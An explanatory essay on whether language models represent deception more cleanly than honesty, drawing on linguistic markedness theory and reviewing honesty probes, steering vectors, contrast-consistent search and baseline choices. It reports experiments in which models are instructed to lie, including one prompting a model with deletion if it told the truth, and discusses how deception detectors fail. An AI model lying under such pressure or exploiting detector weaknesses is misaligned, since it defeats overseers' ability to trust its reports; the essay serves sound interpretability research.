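# Are marked concepts such as deception represented more cleanly than their unmarked opposites in language models?

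## What are marked and unmarked concepts?

In linguistics, markedness is a relation between two opposites in which one, the unmarked member, is the default and the other, the marked member, stands out against it. For example, "honest" is unmarked and "dishonest" is marked. English speakers ask how honest someone is when they have no idea of the answer, but tend to ask how dishonest someone is only when they already suspect dishonesty. Comrie, in *Markedness*, defines the unmarked value as the more usual, expected and natural one, and the marked value as the other. Linguists developed the idea for speech sounds in the 1930s and then extended it to grammar and vocabulary.

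The same asymmetry may matter for large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose a company sells an "honesty detector" for such a model. The detector is a probe, a small statistical classifier that takes in numbers the model computes while writing an answer and returns a score between 0 and 1. To build it, the company's engineers collected these numbers from answers the model gave when told to be honest and when told to lie, then fitted a rule that separates the two groups. The rule may separate them very well without detecting honesty. Perhaps the model's computations change in a recognisable way when it lies and show no particular pattern when it doesn't. A high honesty score would then mean only that the signs of lying are missing, so a soup recipe would also get a high score.

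The question is whether language models represent the marked member of a pair of opposites (deception, danger, unhelpfulness) more distinctly than the unmarked one. For deception, this would mean that deceptive text shifts the model's internal numbers further and more consistently away from their values for ordinary text than honest text does. If so, tools named after honesty, safety or helpfulness would capture little more than the absence of deception, danger or unhelpfulness. Linguistics cannot settle this, but it offers a fairly exact account of how one of two opposites can be a mere absence, and a long argument about whether "markedness" is a single thing.

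### Marks in sounds and in meanings

In 1939, the Prague School linguist Nikolai Trubetzkoy classified oppositions between speech sounds as privative, gradual or equipollent. In a privative opposition, one member has a property, called the "mark", that the other lacks. A nasal vowel, for example, has nasality and an oral vowel does not. In a gradual opposition, the members have the same property to different degrees, as vowels differ in height. In an equipollent opposition, each member has its own distinguishing property, as "p" is made with the lips and "k" with the back of the tongue. According to Bybee's *Markedness* (2010), the notion of a marked member originally applied only to privative oppositions.

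It is not always obvious which member of a pair is marked. *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)* (Haspelmath, 2006) describes how Trubetzkoy treated "t" and "d". One could say that "d" has voice and "t" lacks it. But "t" is also usually tense and "d" lax, so one could equally say that "t" has tenseness and "d" lacks it. Trubetzkoy decided by looking at positions where the contrast disappears and treating the sound that still occurs there as unmarked. In German, only "t" can occur at the end of a syllable, so "t" is unmarked, and *Bund* ("federation") and *bunt* ("colourful") sound alike (example from Diessel's lecture slides, *Markedness*).

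Roman Jakobson, Trubetzkoy's colleague, applied the idea to meanings. In one of his Russian examples, the marked word *oslica* means a female donkey. The unmarked word *osël* is the ordinary word for a donkey of either sex, but it can also convey that the donkey is not female. The linguist Linda Waugh later called the first reading of the unmarked word the zero-meaning and the second the minus-meaning. In Haspelmath's summary, the contrast between marked and unmarked words is between A and "indifference between A and non-A", rather than between A and non-A.

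If deception is property A, honesty can be understood in three ways. On the zero reading, a model has nothing that corresponds to honesty, and its internal state during an honest answer is the same as during text where neither honesty nor deception comes up. On the minus reading, the model represents that deception could have occurred and did not. On the equipollent reading, honesty has content of its own, such as an effort to disclose what one knows when silence would be easier. The company's honesty detector could score well in any of these cases, because honest and deceptive answers differ in each.

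The minus-meaning depends heavily on context. A Russian speaker who is asked whether an animal is an *oslica* (a female donkey) can answer "No, an *osël*" and mean a male, because the question has set up a contrast. Comparing honest with deceptive answers also sets up a contrast, and a concept with no content of its own can seem to have some when it is compared only with its opposite. Haspelmath adds that this behaviour is partly a convention for particular words. Nobody answers "Is that a bus?" with "No, a vehicle", although "vehicle" is more general than "bus" just as *osël* is more general than *oslica*. "Lion" and "lioness" also behave differently from "cow" and "bull". So even in human language, what is true of one pair of opposites may not be true of another.

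### Tests for pairs of adjectives

The most visible test for markedness is an added prefix or suffix. "Dishonest" is "honest" plus *dis-*, so it is the marked word. Frequency is another test, since the unmarked word is usually more common. For example, "true" is about five times as common as "false" in the English counts that Haspelmath reproduces.

For many pairs, no affix shows which word is marked, so linguists use questions instead. "How old is she?" presupposes nothing about her age and can be asked about a baby, while "How young is she?" presupposes that she is young. Similarly, "How honest is she?" leaves every answer open, while "How dishonest is she?" presupposes some dishonesty. A related test is which word names the whole scale. hellog (2014), a blog on the history of English, gives the examples of length, depth and strength, which also cover short, shallow and weak things, whereas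 "shortness" tends to suggest the short end. "Honesty" likewise names both the whole scale and its upper end, so a detector that measures position on the honesty scale need not measure a substance called honesty.

The blog takes its tests from a list of eight in Lehrer's *Markedness and antonymy* (1985). Another test on the list uses measure phrases, since people say a flight is two hours long but not two hours short. Joseph Greenberg, whose 1966 book made markedness a tool for comparing languages, observed that many languages have no separate word for "bad" and express it as "not good" (quoted in linguistlaura, 2012, a linguistics blog). He knew of no language that lacks a separate word for "good" and expresses it as "not bad".

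Negation produces a further asymmetry, the one closest to the problem of the honesty detector. Fraenkel and Schul (2008) studied negated adjectives and distinguished contraries, which lie on a continuum with a middle ground (hot and cold), from contradictories, which have no middle ground. They predicted that a negated marked adjective would be milder in meaning than its antonym, that this would be true to a lesser degree of a negated unmarked adjective, and that the gap would be wider for contraries. They found the difference between marked and unmarked words, with "not cold" falling further short of "hot" than "not hot" does of "cold". *Asymmetric inference towards the antonym* reports two experiments in which the asymmetry was larger for pairs that share a stem, such as happy and unhappy, than for pairs that do not.

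By this reasoning, calling someone "not dishonest" is a noticeably weaker claim than calling them "honest". Honest and dishonest are also contraries in practice, since a weather table or a line of a song is neither in any interesting sense. A score based only on the absence of signs of deception supports the weaker claim, "not dishonest", and anyone who reads it as a measure of honesty is making the stronger one.

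### One word for several properties

The tests often agree, which is why linguists came to treat markedness as a single property, but there are exceptions. "Independent" has the prefix, yet "dependent" is hardly the default term. "Selfish" is the plain form and "unselfish" the derived one, although 93 of the 100 students questioned in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (Zajonc, 1965) judged "unselfish" to have the more favourable meaning. Lehrer noted that standard treatments of antonyms base their claims on a few examples, usually about twenty, that happen to fit.

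Haspelmath goes further and argues that linguists should give up the term "markedness". He counts twelve senses of it in the literature. Some concern complexity, such as having an extra piece of meaning or an extra affix. Others concern difficulty for the speaker, or abnormality, including rarity in texts and rarity in the world. Most writers use one or two of these senses and seem unaware of the rest. In his view, frequency explains most of the asymmetries between marked and unmarked expressions. Speakers shorten what they say often and name rarer things by adding to common expressions, so the kind of egg people eat at breakfast is an "egg" and a rarer kind is an "ostrich egg". Where that account works, "frequent" and "rare" are better words than "unmarked" and "marked". Bybee agrees that the terms have drifted until they mean little more than usual and unusual, but holds that the asymmetries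 behind them are real and need explaining.

One conflict among these senses matters for language models. In Trubetzkoy's definition, the marked member has the property and the unmarked member lacks it, but adjectives of size reverse this. Bybee reports Greenberg's finding that in pairs such as long and short, deep and shallow, or wide and narrow, the unmarked word means having extent and the marked word means lacking it. She cites the psycholinguists Herbert and Eve Clark, whose explanation is that a line remains a line however long it gets, but disappears if it keeps getting shorter. So a word can be marked by the usual tests and still name an absence. Someone who expects a model to represent the marked pole more clearly has to decide whether they expect this because that pole departs from the default or because it names the presence of something.

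Markedness is also related to valence, which is how positive or negative a word is. Ingram, Hand and Maciejewski (2016), in *Exploring the Measurement of Markedness and Its Relationship with Other Linguistic Variables*, tried to measure markedness directly. They gave 50 native English speakers 154 antonym pairs from Zajonc's list, with the two words of each pair on separate sheets. Participants matched the words and typed each pair in the order that felt most appropriate. The researchers treated the first word as the unmarked one, since fixed phrases such as "yes and no" tend to put the unmarked word first. For pairs without a shared stem, such as near and far, only valence predicted the order. Each step up on a seven-point valence scale raised a word's chance of coming first by 19 percentage points. For pairs such as fasten and unfasten, the affix was the main predictor and valence added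 a little. Frequency did not improve the predictions for either group.

That last result is weaker evidence against Haspelmath than it first appears. If rarity causes a word to acquire an affix, then a regression that already includes the affix leaves frequency little to explain. This can't account for near and far, which have no affix and for which frequency still added nothing. But the order in which people type two words measures only a small part of what linguists have meant by markedness.

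About 77 percent of the marked words had negative valence, but some did not. In "lost and found," for example, the negative word comes first. Ingram and colleagues therefore advise valence researchers to include pairs in which the unmarked word is the negative one. The advice also applies to AI research, because if a model represents deception more clearly than honesty, the cause might be that deception is marked or that it is bad.

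### The vocabulary of AI safety

The table shows the results of the tests for six pairs that recur in work on AI safety. The question and scale-name entries are judgements about English usage, and some speakers will disagree, most likely over "dangerous". The last column is separate from the tests and shows which word in each pair names something present rather than something missing.

| Pair | Affix | Neutral question; name of the scale | Marked word | Word for something present |
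|---|---|---|---|---|
| honest / dishonest | *dis-* on "dishonest" | "How honest?"; honesty | dishonest | open to dispute |
| honest / deceptive | none connects them | "How honest?"; honesty | deceptive | deceptive, and perhaps honest |
| helpful / unhelpful | *un-* on "unhelpful" | "How helpful?"; helpfulness | unhelpful | helpful |
| safe / unsafe | *un-* on "unsafe" | "How safe?"; safety | unsafe | unsafe |
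| safe / dangerous | none connects them | "How safe?", often also "How dangerous?"; safety or danger | dangerous, weakly | dangerous |
| harmful / harmless | *-ful* on one, *-less* on the other | "How harmful?"; harmfulness | harmless | harmful |

In the last pair, the marked term is the good one. "Harmless" has the suffix "-less", meaning "without", and asking how harmless a drug is presupposes that it does no great harm. The marked term is therefore not always the bad one, although it usually is.

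The two right-hand columns agree for danger and for deception but differ for helpfulness and harm. An unhelpful answer departs from what people expect of a chatbot, but help consists of something present in the text, such as a working program or a correct diagnosis. Unhelpfulness should be the clearer concept if models represent departures from the default more distinctly, whereas helpfulness should be clearer if they represent whatever is present in the text more distinctly. Both ideas predict the same result for deception, so evidence about deception alone cannot distinguish them.

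"Honest" and "deceptive" are also not exact opposites, although AI researchers often pair them. A salesman can deceive a customer using only true sentences, and an actor can say false things on stage without deceiving anyone. "Deceptive" implies an agent, an audience and a false belief, none of which is implied by a mere lack of honesty.

Defaults also depend on the setting. Haspelmath gives the example of "nurse" and "male nurse", where the masculine term, usually the unmarked one, is marked because most nurses were women. For a model, honesty may likewise be the default in an encyclopedia and deception the default in a spy novel, so a pair that passes every test in the dictionary sense could behave differently in a particular body of text.

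### Activations, directions, probes and steering vectors

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. This list, called the activation at that layer and token, is a vector **h** with *d* entries, or a point in *d*-dimensional space, where *d* is typically in the thousands. A single entry rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise.

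Combinations of entries are more informative. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond, at least roughly, to directions in this space. A direction is a vector **v**. The dot product **v** · **h**, the sum of the products of matching entries, measures how far an activation **h** lies along that direction. If a direction tracks whether a text is in French, French passages will have higher dot products with it than English passages.

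A probe is a simple classifier that looks for such a direction. Researchers give it activations with labels, for example "honest" and "deceptive", and it learns a vector of weights **w** and a constant *b* such that **w** · **h** + *b* comes out positive for one label and negative for the other. A standard formula then turns this sum into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(**w** · **h** + *b*))

The probe only reads the model's activations and does not change the model. If it performs well on new examples, the activations contain information that separates the two labels, but the model may not use that information.

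It also doesn't show which label the information is about. Reversing the signs of **w** and *b* changes the probability *p* to 1 − *p*, which turns the honesty detector into a deception detector that makes the same mistakes on the same answers. The engineers gave the detector two classes and no neutral one, so its training didn't determine where neutral text should fall between them. Trubetzkoy had the same difficulty with "t" and "d", and had to look beyond the contrast itself to resolve it.

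A steering vector changes a model's activations, whereas a probe only reads them. While the model generates text, researchers add a multiple of a vector **v** to the activations at one or more layers, replacing **h** with **h** + α**v**. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the other way. If the model then lies less often, the intervention has affected its behaviour, which researchers cannot show with a probe alone. The naming problem remains, however. When researchers derive an honesty vector by subtracting the average activation of deceptive answers from that of honest ones, the deception vector from the same answers is its exact negative, so adding one is the same as subtracting the other.

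## What can a contrast between honest and deceptive prompts show?

Zou, Phan and colleagues introduced representation reading, a common method for finding honesty vectors, in *Representation Engineering* (2023). They put each of a set of true statements into two inputs. In one input, the user tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the true statement follows as the model's reply. The other input is identical except that the person is dishonest. The researchers cut the reply off after each token and recorded the activation at the last token before the cut. The two inputs differ only in the instruction, so any difference between their activations comes from it.

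Next, they subtracted one activation in each pair from the other and scaled the differences to the same length. They then applied principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most. They used this direction, the first principal component, as the honesty vector. Its dot product with a new activation gives an honesty score. Between 5 and 128 pairs are typically enough.

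PCA finds a line through the data but not which end of it is honest, so Zou and colleagues used labelled examples to point the vector in the direction that gave honest examples higher scores. They also reversed the sign of every second difference before running PCA, which measures variation around the average and would otherwise subtract out whatever the differences have in common.

The vector distinguished new honest-person prompts from dishonest-person prompts more than 90 percent of the time. To build a lie detector, the researchers reversed the sign of the honesty score at each of the 20 middle layers and added up the results.

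Both inputs in a pair contain true replies and differ only in the character that the user assigns to the model. The vector may therefore track an assigned role, or an expectation that a lie is coming, as much as lying itself.

The general version of the method includes something like a neutral condition, because it compares a task that requires some function with a reference task that doesn't. For honesty, however, Zou and colleagues used dishonesty as the reference task, "to increase the separability of the desired neural activity". This makes sense for a detector, since opposite instructions should produce a larger difference. But it removes the condition that would show how far honesty and dishonesty each lie from ordinary text.

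### Other ways to find a direction

A simpler method skips PCA and subtracts the mean activation of one class from the mean of the other. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that this difference in means is the single vector that moves negative examples onto their positive partners with the smallest average squared error. When they steered a Llama chat model with 7 billion parameters toward corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction, the model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 86 percent with the difference in means, 79 percent with the weights of a trained classifier and 64 percent with PCA.

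Im and Li explain the weakness of PCA with an idealised case in which all the differences are identical, so there is no variation for PCA to find. But their formula leaves out the step in which Zou and colleagues reverse every second difference. With that step, PCA would recover the right line in this case. The criticism therefore applies to Im and Li's formula, but less clearly to the original method.

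Contrast-consistent search does without labels during training. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, took questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and gave the model each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". From every "Yes" activation they subtracted the mean of all the "Yes" activations, and they did the same for "No", so that a probe could not succeed merely by recognising the last word. They then trained a probe to output two probabilities for each question, *p*⁺ that the "Yes" version is true and *p*⁻ that the "No" version is true, while minimising

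[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

The consistency term on the left is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term on the right stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Across five models, the method answered 71.2 percent of questions correctly on average, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own calibrated outputs. The formula doesn't determine which side means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both labellings and kept the better one.

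This method assumes a symmetry that matters for markedness. The consistency term pushes the probabilities of the two answers to sum to one, and Burns and colleagues compare the confidence term to the law of excluded middle, by which every statement is either true or false. Both terms suit the answers to a clear-cut question, which are contradictories, meaning that exactly one is true. Honest and deceptive are contraries, meaning that a text can't be both but can be neither. A probe trained this way would have to classify a neutral text, such as a soup recipe, as one or the other.

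The symmetry also doesn't guarantee that the probe has found truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the formula perfectly. In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to chance (50 percent), and many probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When the prompts instead mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the film, the probes predicted Alice's opinion. PCA made similar mistakes. A clean separation within contrast pairs may therefore reflect something other than the concept the researchers intended.

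Some researchers use one-sided contrasts, which compare a single pole with a condition meant to be neutral. Wang, Zhang and Sun (2025), in *When Thinking LLMs Lie*, did this with the reasoning model QwQ-32B. In one set of prompts they told the model it would be deleted if it revealed the truth, and in the other they left out the threat. The resulting vector detected deception with 89 percent accuracy. But the neutral prompts also lacked the phrase "Unknown by the user", so the two sets differed in secrecy as well as in the threat, and a one-sided contrast picks up every such difference.

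The same researchers also compared honest prompts with a baseline. They gave the model a role with a guilty secret, such as a prison guard who smuggles contraband, and either instructed it to be honest or, for the baseline, told it that it could choose to lie. The baseline is hardly neutral, since it mentions lying. The answers in the honest class were also not very honest. A second model rated answers for deception from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.53 with the honesty instruction and 0.70 without it.

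In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) averaged the activations for a target set of texts and subtracted a baseline, the average for a general sample of training text. The subtraction is necessary because activations share a large offset from zero, so researchers have to measure a neutral point instead of using zero. Without the subtraction, the average activations for fantasy, science fiction and sports stories in GPT-2 XL were most closely associated with the same five words, including "unthinkable" and "enormous". After the subtraction, the words for fantasy included "enchanted" and "magical".

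### Why a two-class score cannot single out a pole

Researchers often grade a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 means perfect performance. Suppose a deception detector gives three deceptive answers the scores 5, 6 and 9 and three honest answers the scores 1, 2 and 7. The deceptive answer scores higher in seven of the nine possible deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

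Reversing the sign of every score turns the deception detector into an honesty detector that makes the same mistakes. The honest answers now score −1, −2 and −7, and the deceptive ones score −5, −6 and −9. The honest answer scores higher in the same seven of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is again 0.78.

The 0.78 also doesn't measure how honest and deceptive answers compare with ordinary text. If soup recipes score about 2 on the original scale, most honest answers look like recipes and deceptive ones stand out. If recipes score about 6, deceptive answers look ordinary and the ones that stand out are mostly honest. A test with only honest and deceptive answers gives 0.78 in both cases.

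More elaborate two-class scores can have the same limitation. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied contrast-consistent search to 16 models, using pairs of harmful and safe statements. They proposed one score for whether a model that accepts the safe statement also rejects the harmful one, and another for whether it accepts both or rejects both. These scores can show whether a model confuses the two poles, but not which pole it represents more cleanly, because swapping the safe and harmful statements in the formulas changes neither score.

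### Five measures of a cleaner pole

To compare the poles, researchers need a neutral condition and a definition of "cleaner". At least five definitions are reasonable.

| Measure | What to compute for each pole | Sign of a cleaner pole |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement from baseline | Distance from the neutral mean to the pole's mean, relative to the usual scatter | Larger distance |
| Spread within the class | Average squared distance of the pole's activations from their own mean | Smaller spread |
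| Number of directions needed | How many directions a classifier needs to separate the pole from neutral text | Fewer directions |
| Detection against unrelated text | AUROC for the pole's examples against material such as recipes or computer code | Higher AUROC |
| Causal effect | Change in behaviour after adding the pole's displacement, scaled to a fixed length | Larger change |

These measures can disagree. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) includes a three-dimensional plot of activations from Gemma 12B, taken at sentence boundaries as it reasoned toward honest or deceptive answers. The honest points cover a wide area and the deceptive ones form smaller islands. Deception looks cleaner if measured by spread, but several separate islands may need several directions, which would make it look less clean if measured by the number of directions. The plot is weak evidence about spread because it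 shows only three dimensions, and the deceptive points would tend to cover a smaller area anyway if the sample contained fewer of them.

Testing whether a detector can tell deceptive text from unrelated text comes closest to measuring what a buyer of an honesty detector cares about. The test is demanding because deception probes often do worse on new kinds of text. The comparison texts should also include some that discuss lying without being deceptive. Zou and colleagues' detector reacted to the phrase "say that I did better" in an answer where the model mentioned the option of lying about a grade and then rejected it.

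A direction can also detect a concept accurately but have little effect on behaviour. When Zou and colleagues compared methods for finding a direction for utility, or how good a situation is for the people in it, logistic regression gave the most accurate classifier. Yet pushing the model's activations along that direction hardly changed its behaviour. The effect of adding a vector also depends on how the model already behaves. Im and Li found that, on questions where the model already favoured the corrigible answer, adding the corrigibility vector lowered the average probability of that answer by 44 percentage points, although the same vector helped over the whole test set. So if an honesty vector changes little in a model that is already honest, the reason may be only that the model had little room to become more honest.

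### Pole share

With a neutral baseline, researchers can also split a contrast direction between its two poles. Let **H**, **D** and **N** be the mean activations for honest, deceptive and neutral prompts. The displacement of the honest pole is **a** = **H** − **N** and that of the deceptive pole is **b** = **D** − **N**. The difference-in-means direction from honest to deceptive is then

**d** = **D** − **H** = **b** − **a**

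The baseline has cancelled, so **d** alone contains no information about it. Taking the dot product of both sides with **d** gives **d** · **d** = **b** · **d** − **a** · **d**, and dividing by **d** · **d** gives

1 = (**b** · **d**) / (**d** · **d**) + (−**a** · **d**) / (**d** · **d**)

The first fraction is the deception share, the part of the contrast that comes from deceptive prompts moving away from neutral. The second is the honesty share, which has a minus sign because honest prompts add to the contrast by moving the opposite way.

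In a model with only two dimensions, if **b** = (3, 2) and **a** = (−1, 2), then **d** = (4, 0) and **d** · **d** = 16. Since **b** · **d** = 12, the deception share is 12/16, or 0.75. Since **a** · **d** = −4, the honesty share is 4/16, or 0.25.

Both displacements have a second coordinate of 2. It might stand for "honesty is the topic", which is true of an instruction to be honest and of an instruction to lie, but not of a soup recipe. This coordinate cancels in **d** but still affects the angle between the displacements. The cosine of **a** and **b**, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposites, is about 0.12. It is near 0 because the displacements are opposed in the first coordinate and agree in the second, so it doesn't show that honesty and deception are unrelated.

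The same **d** is compatible with very different values of **a** and **b**:

| Honest displacement **a** | Deceptive displacement **b** | Contrast **d** | Deception share | Honesty share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | (3, 2) | (4, 0) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| (0, 2) | (4, 2) | (4, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (−4, 2) | (0, 2) | (4, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 2) | (5, 2) | (4, 0) | 1.25 | −0.25 |

In the second row, an honesty instruction brings up the topic but doesn't move the model along the contrast, so a vector named "honesty" would be purely the reverse of deception. In the third row, the roles of honesty and deception are swapped. A share can also be negative, as in the last row, where honest prompts move the model slightly toward deception. This might happen if any mention of honesty also brings up deception.

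A probe trained on honest and deceptive prompts could look the same in all four rows. Pole share distinguishes the rows, but it is an incomplete measure of cleanness because it does not account for how widely each class is spread and counts only movement along **d**. If honesty were also represented along another direction, and deceptive prompts shared that component, pole share would not capture it.

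*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) found a shared component of this kind in real models, but for correct and incorrect answers rather than honest and deceptive ones. The researchers gave models science questions followed by the correct answer, a wrong answer or nothing. The "standard" displacement runs from no answer to the correct answer, like **a** or **b** above. The "contrastive" displacement runs from wrong answers to the correct one, like **d** with its sign reversed. The researchers averaged each displacement over fifty questions and used each average to choose among the options in new questions.

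The standard displacement was much more consistent than the contrastive one, with an average length 27 to 60 times the typical scatter, compared with 8 to 15 times. But using it to pick answers on a four-option test gave only 27.6 percent accuracy in the model Gemma-2-2B, barely above guessing, while the contrastive displacement reached 66.5 percent. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B showed the same pattern at the layers the researchers selected. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the standard displacement encodes "answer-ness", the change that occurs when any answer follows a question.

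One layer of the Llama model was an exception. The two displacements there had a cosine of about 0.99, and the standard one did slightly better, with 58.0 percent against 53.2. So a one-sided contrast sometimes works. But in general, a large and consistent shift from neutral to deceptive prompts doesn't by itself show that a model represents deception cleanly, because honest prompts may cause much of the same shift.

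### The choice of baseline

Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, measured how both honest and deceptive instructions shift a model's activations. They asked models to judge factual statements as "True" or "False" under three instructions. One described the model as an honest assistant that must always be truthful, another as a dishonest assistant that must always be deceptive, and the third only as an AI assistant. To compare the resulting activations, they used a sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

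In Llama-3.1-8B, truthful and neutral instructions produced almost the same average features. Their cosine similarity stayed above 0.95 at every layer, and they shared more than 80 percent of the active features. Deceptive instructions produced a much larger shift, which grew sharply between layers 10 and 16. Extra words about honesty can't explain this shift, because the truthful instruction added about as many. The results from Long and colleagues suggest a deception share near 1, though they did not compute a pole share.

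That result is what one would expect if honesty were only the absence of deception, or if the neutral condition were already honest. On simple affirmative statements, the model answered correctly 97.33 percent of the time with the neutral instruction, 97.14 percent with the truthful one, and 10.25 percent with the deceptive one. Developers train chat assistants to answer correctly, so telling one to be truthful changes little. If the model has a rich representation of honesty that is active whenever it answers a question, subtracting the neutral mean removes that representation from the honest pole.

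This is the main difficulty with all measures that use a baseline. Choosing the uninstructed assistant as neutral partly assumes that honesty is the default, and the measurement then appears to confirm it. In the example with shares of 0.75 and 0.25, if the baseline moves one unit toward the honest pole while the honest and deceptive means stay fixed, the displacements become (0, 2) and (4, 2), and the deception share rises to 1.

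Long and colleagues' deceptive instruction told the model to assess statements *incorrectly*, so it had to work out the right answer and then reverse it. This misled nobody, because the user had asked for the wrong answer. A game of opposites might produce much the same shift. Not every model complied, either. Mistral-7B still gave the correct answer to 92 percent of the affirmative statements under the deceptive instruction, so a researcher who labelled its activations by instruction would label mostly correct answers "deceptive".

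Other baselines also have drawbacks. Using general text, as Jorgensen and colleagues did, avoids the assumption of an honest assistant, but that text includes novels, advertisements and arguments, which may contain lies. Honest and deceptive replies would also both differ from it because they come from an assistant, much as correct and incorrect answers both differ from no answer. A prompt that lets the model choose between lying and honesty, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, puts the topic of lying into the baseline. A deception share calculated from a single baseline depends on that baseline as well as on the model, but researchers can calculate the shares with several baselines and see whether they agree.

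## Why might training text leave the two poles represented differently?

A language model forms its representations while learning to predict the next token in its training text. If deceptive instructions move a model further from its ordinary state than honest ones do, that text may be part of the cause. Words are the easiest thing to count in it.

*Positive words carry less information than negative words* (Garcia, Garas and Schweitzer, 2011) used three lists of words that volunteers had rated for pleasantness, with about 1,000 words in English, 2,900 in German and 1,000 in Spanish. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rating in each list was close to neutral. Weighting each word by its frequency in a Google collection of web text raised the average to 0.31 in English, 0.20 in German and 0.24 in Spanish, because people wrote the pleasant words more often.

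A common word carries little information, in the technical sense that a reader could more easily have guessed it. If a word *w* makes up a fraction P(*w*) of all text, its self-information is

I(*w*) = −log P(*w*)

"Party" occurs 144.7 times per million words and carries 12.8 bits of self-information (using base-2 logarithms), while "distressed" occurs 1.6 times and carries 19.3. Across the lists, self-information fell as pleasantness rose, with correlations of −0.37 in English, −0.33 in German and −0.40 in Spanish. Correlations of this size allow many exceptions. For example, "sunrise" has the same pleasantness rating as "party" but is rarer than "dead".

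The difference in information between negative and positive words shrinks when context is considered. In an example from Garcia and colleagues, "violent" is less informative in a sentence about dangerous murderers than in one about fluffy bunnies. When they estimated information from sequences of four words, the correlation between how positive a word is and how much information it carries weakened to −0.25 in English, −0.16 in Spanish and −0.05 in German, although these estimates are less accurate. A language model can use thousands of words of context, so negative words may be only slightly harder for it to predict than positive ones.

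Pleasantness is also not the same as being unmarked, although the two overlap, as Ingram and colleagues found. Cao, Yamada and Tokunaga (2025), in *On the Distinctive Co-occurrence Characteristics of Antonymy*, looked for 383 pairs of antonyms in 17.7 million sentences of American English. Nearly all the pairs appeared in the same sentence more often than chance would predict, and they were closer together than synonyms or unrelated words. The more frequent antonym tended to come first, but only slightly. On a scale where 1 means always first and −1 means always second, adjectives averaged 0.11, meaning the more frequent one came first roughly 56 percent of the time. Word order is therefore a weak clue to which member of a pair is the default. The closeness may matter more, because it means that "honest" and "dishonest" appear in much the same contexts in a model's training text.

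Models learn pleasantness from text and represent it very early in their processing. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) derived vectors for 171 emotions from six of Google's Gemma 2 models. About two-thirds of the way through each model, the direction along which these vectors varied most correlated with human ratings of pleasantness at 0.71 to 0.78. Hollowell also built emotion vectors from the embedding table, the fixed list of vectors a model looks up before any layer runs, and these already correlated with the ratings at about 0.5. A contrast between honest and deceptive prompts is therefore likely to include some difference in pleasantness before any layer has processed them.

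### What writers leave out

How often a word appears in text can differ from how often the act it describes occurs. A train timetable, a soup recipe and a football report are full of honest statements, but their writers have no reason to call them honest. People tend not to mention what they take for granted, a habit that linguists call reporting bias. In the standard example, most bananas people see are yellow, yet the phrase "green banana" tends to be more frequent in text than "yellow banana".

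*Introducing MARB* (Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez, 2025) connects this habit with markedness through descriptions of people. When a writer says "a girl" without mentioning race, readers assume whatever they take to be normal, whereas "an Asian girl" signals a departure from that norm. In the paper's count of phrases from a 20-billion-word collection of online news, drawn mainly from American sources, "Black" modified 1.6 percent of the mentions of "woman" and "white" modified 0.48 percent, although white Americans outnumber Black Americans by about five to one.

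The marked group is not always named more often in absolute terms. "Asian" modified only 0.13 percent of the mentions, and "white" modified almost four times as many. But the United States has about ten white residents for every Asian one, so writers still mentioned race more readily for Asian women. Reporting bias makes writers more likely to name the marked case, but whether this outweighs the rarity of that case depends on the size of each effect.

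Training text can contain more labelled lies than labelled honest statements even if lies are much rarer. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 statements are lies and the other 980 are honest. If writers comment on the honesty of 10 lies ("he lied", "a false alibi") and 5 honest statements ("she admitted frankly"), the text contains twice as many labelled lies as labelled honest statements. If they instead comment on 30 honest statements, it contains three times as many labelled honest statements as labelled lies. Counting the words "honest" and "dishonest" does not show how often writers comment on each kind of statement, since most comments on lying use neither word.

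Södahl Bladsjö and Muñoz Sánchez also tested whether language models reproduce the habit. They inserted descriptors such as "trans", "cis" or "straight" into sentences such as "I was talking to a woman", and measured how much less predictable each sentence became for six models. Every descriptor made the sentences less predictable, including those for default groups. Reporting bias would partly explain this, since most sentences about a woman mention none of these things. But the descriptors for default groups did not lower predictability especially much. Among racial terms, "black" and "white" lowered it least on average, probably because American writing about race so often contrasts them. Defaults that people argue about get named fairly often, and honesty may be one of them.

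Naming a default can also distort a measurement. *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2024) studied a common test for racial bias, in which researchers insert different racial terms into a sentence and check whether a model's judgement changes. One sentence was "A {race} cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics", which is neutral whichever term is inserted. The models classified each sentence as positive, neutral or negative. On the main set of sentences, most models misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the inserted term was "White" than on average across the groups.

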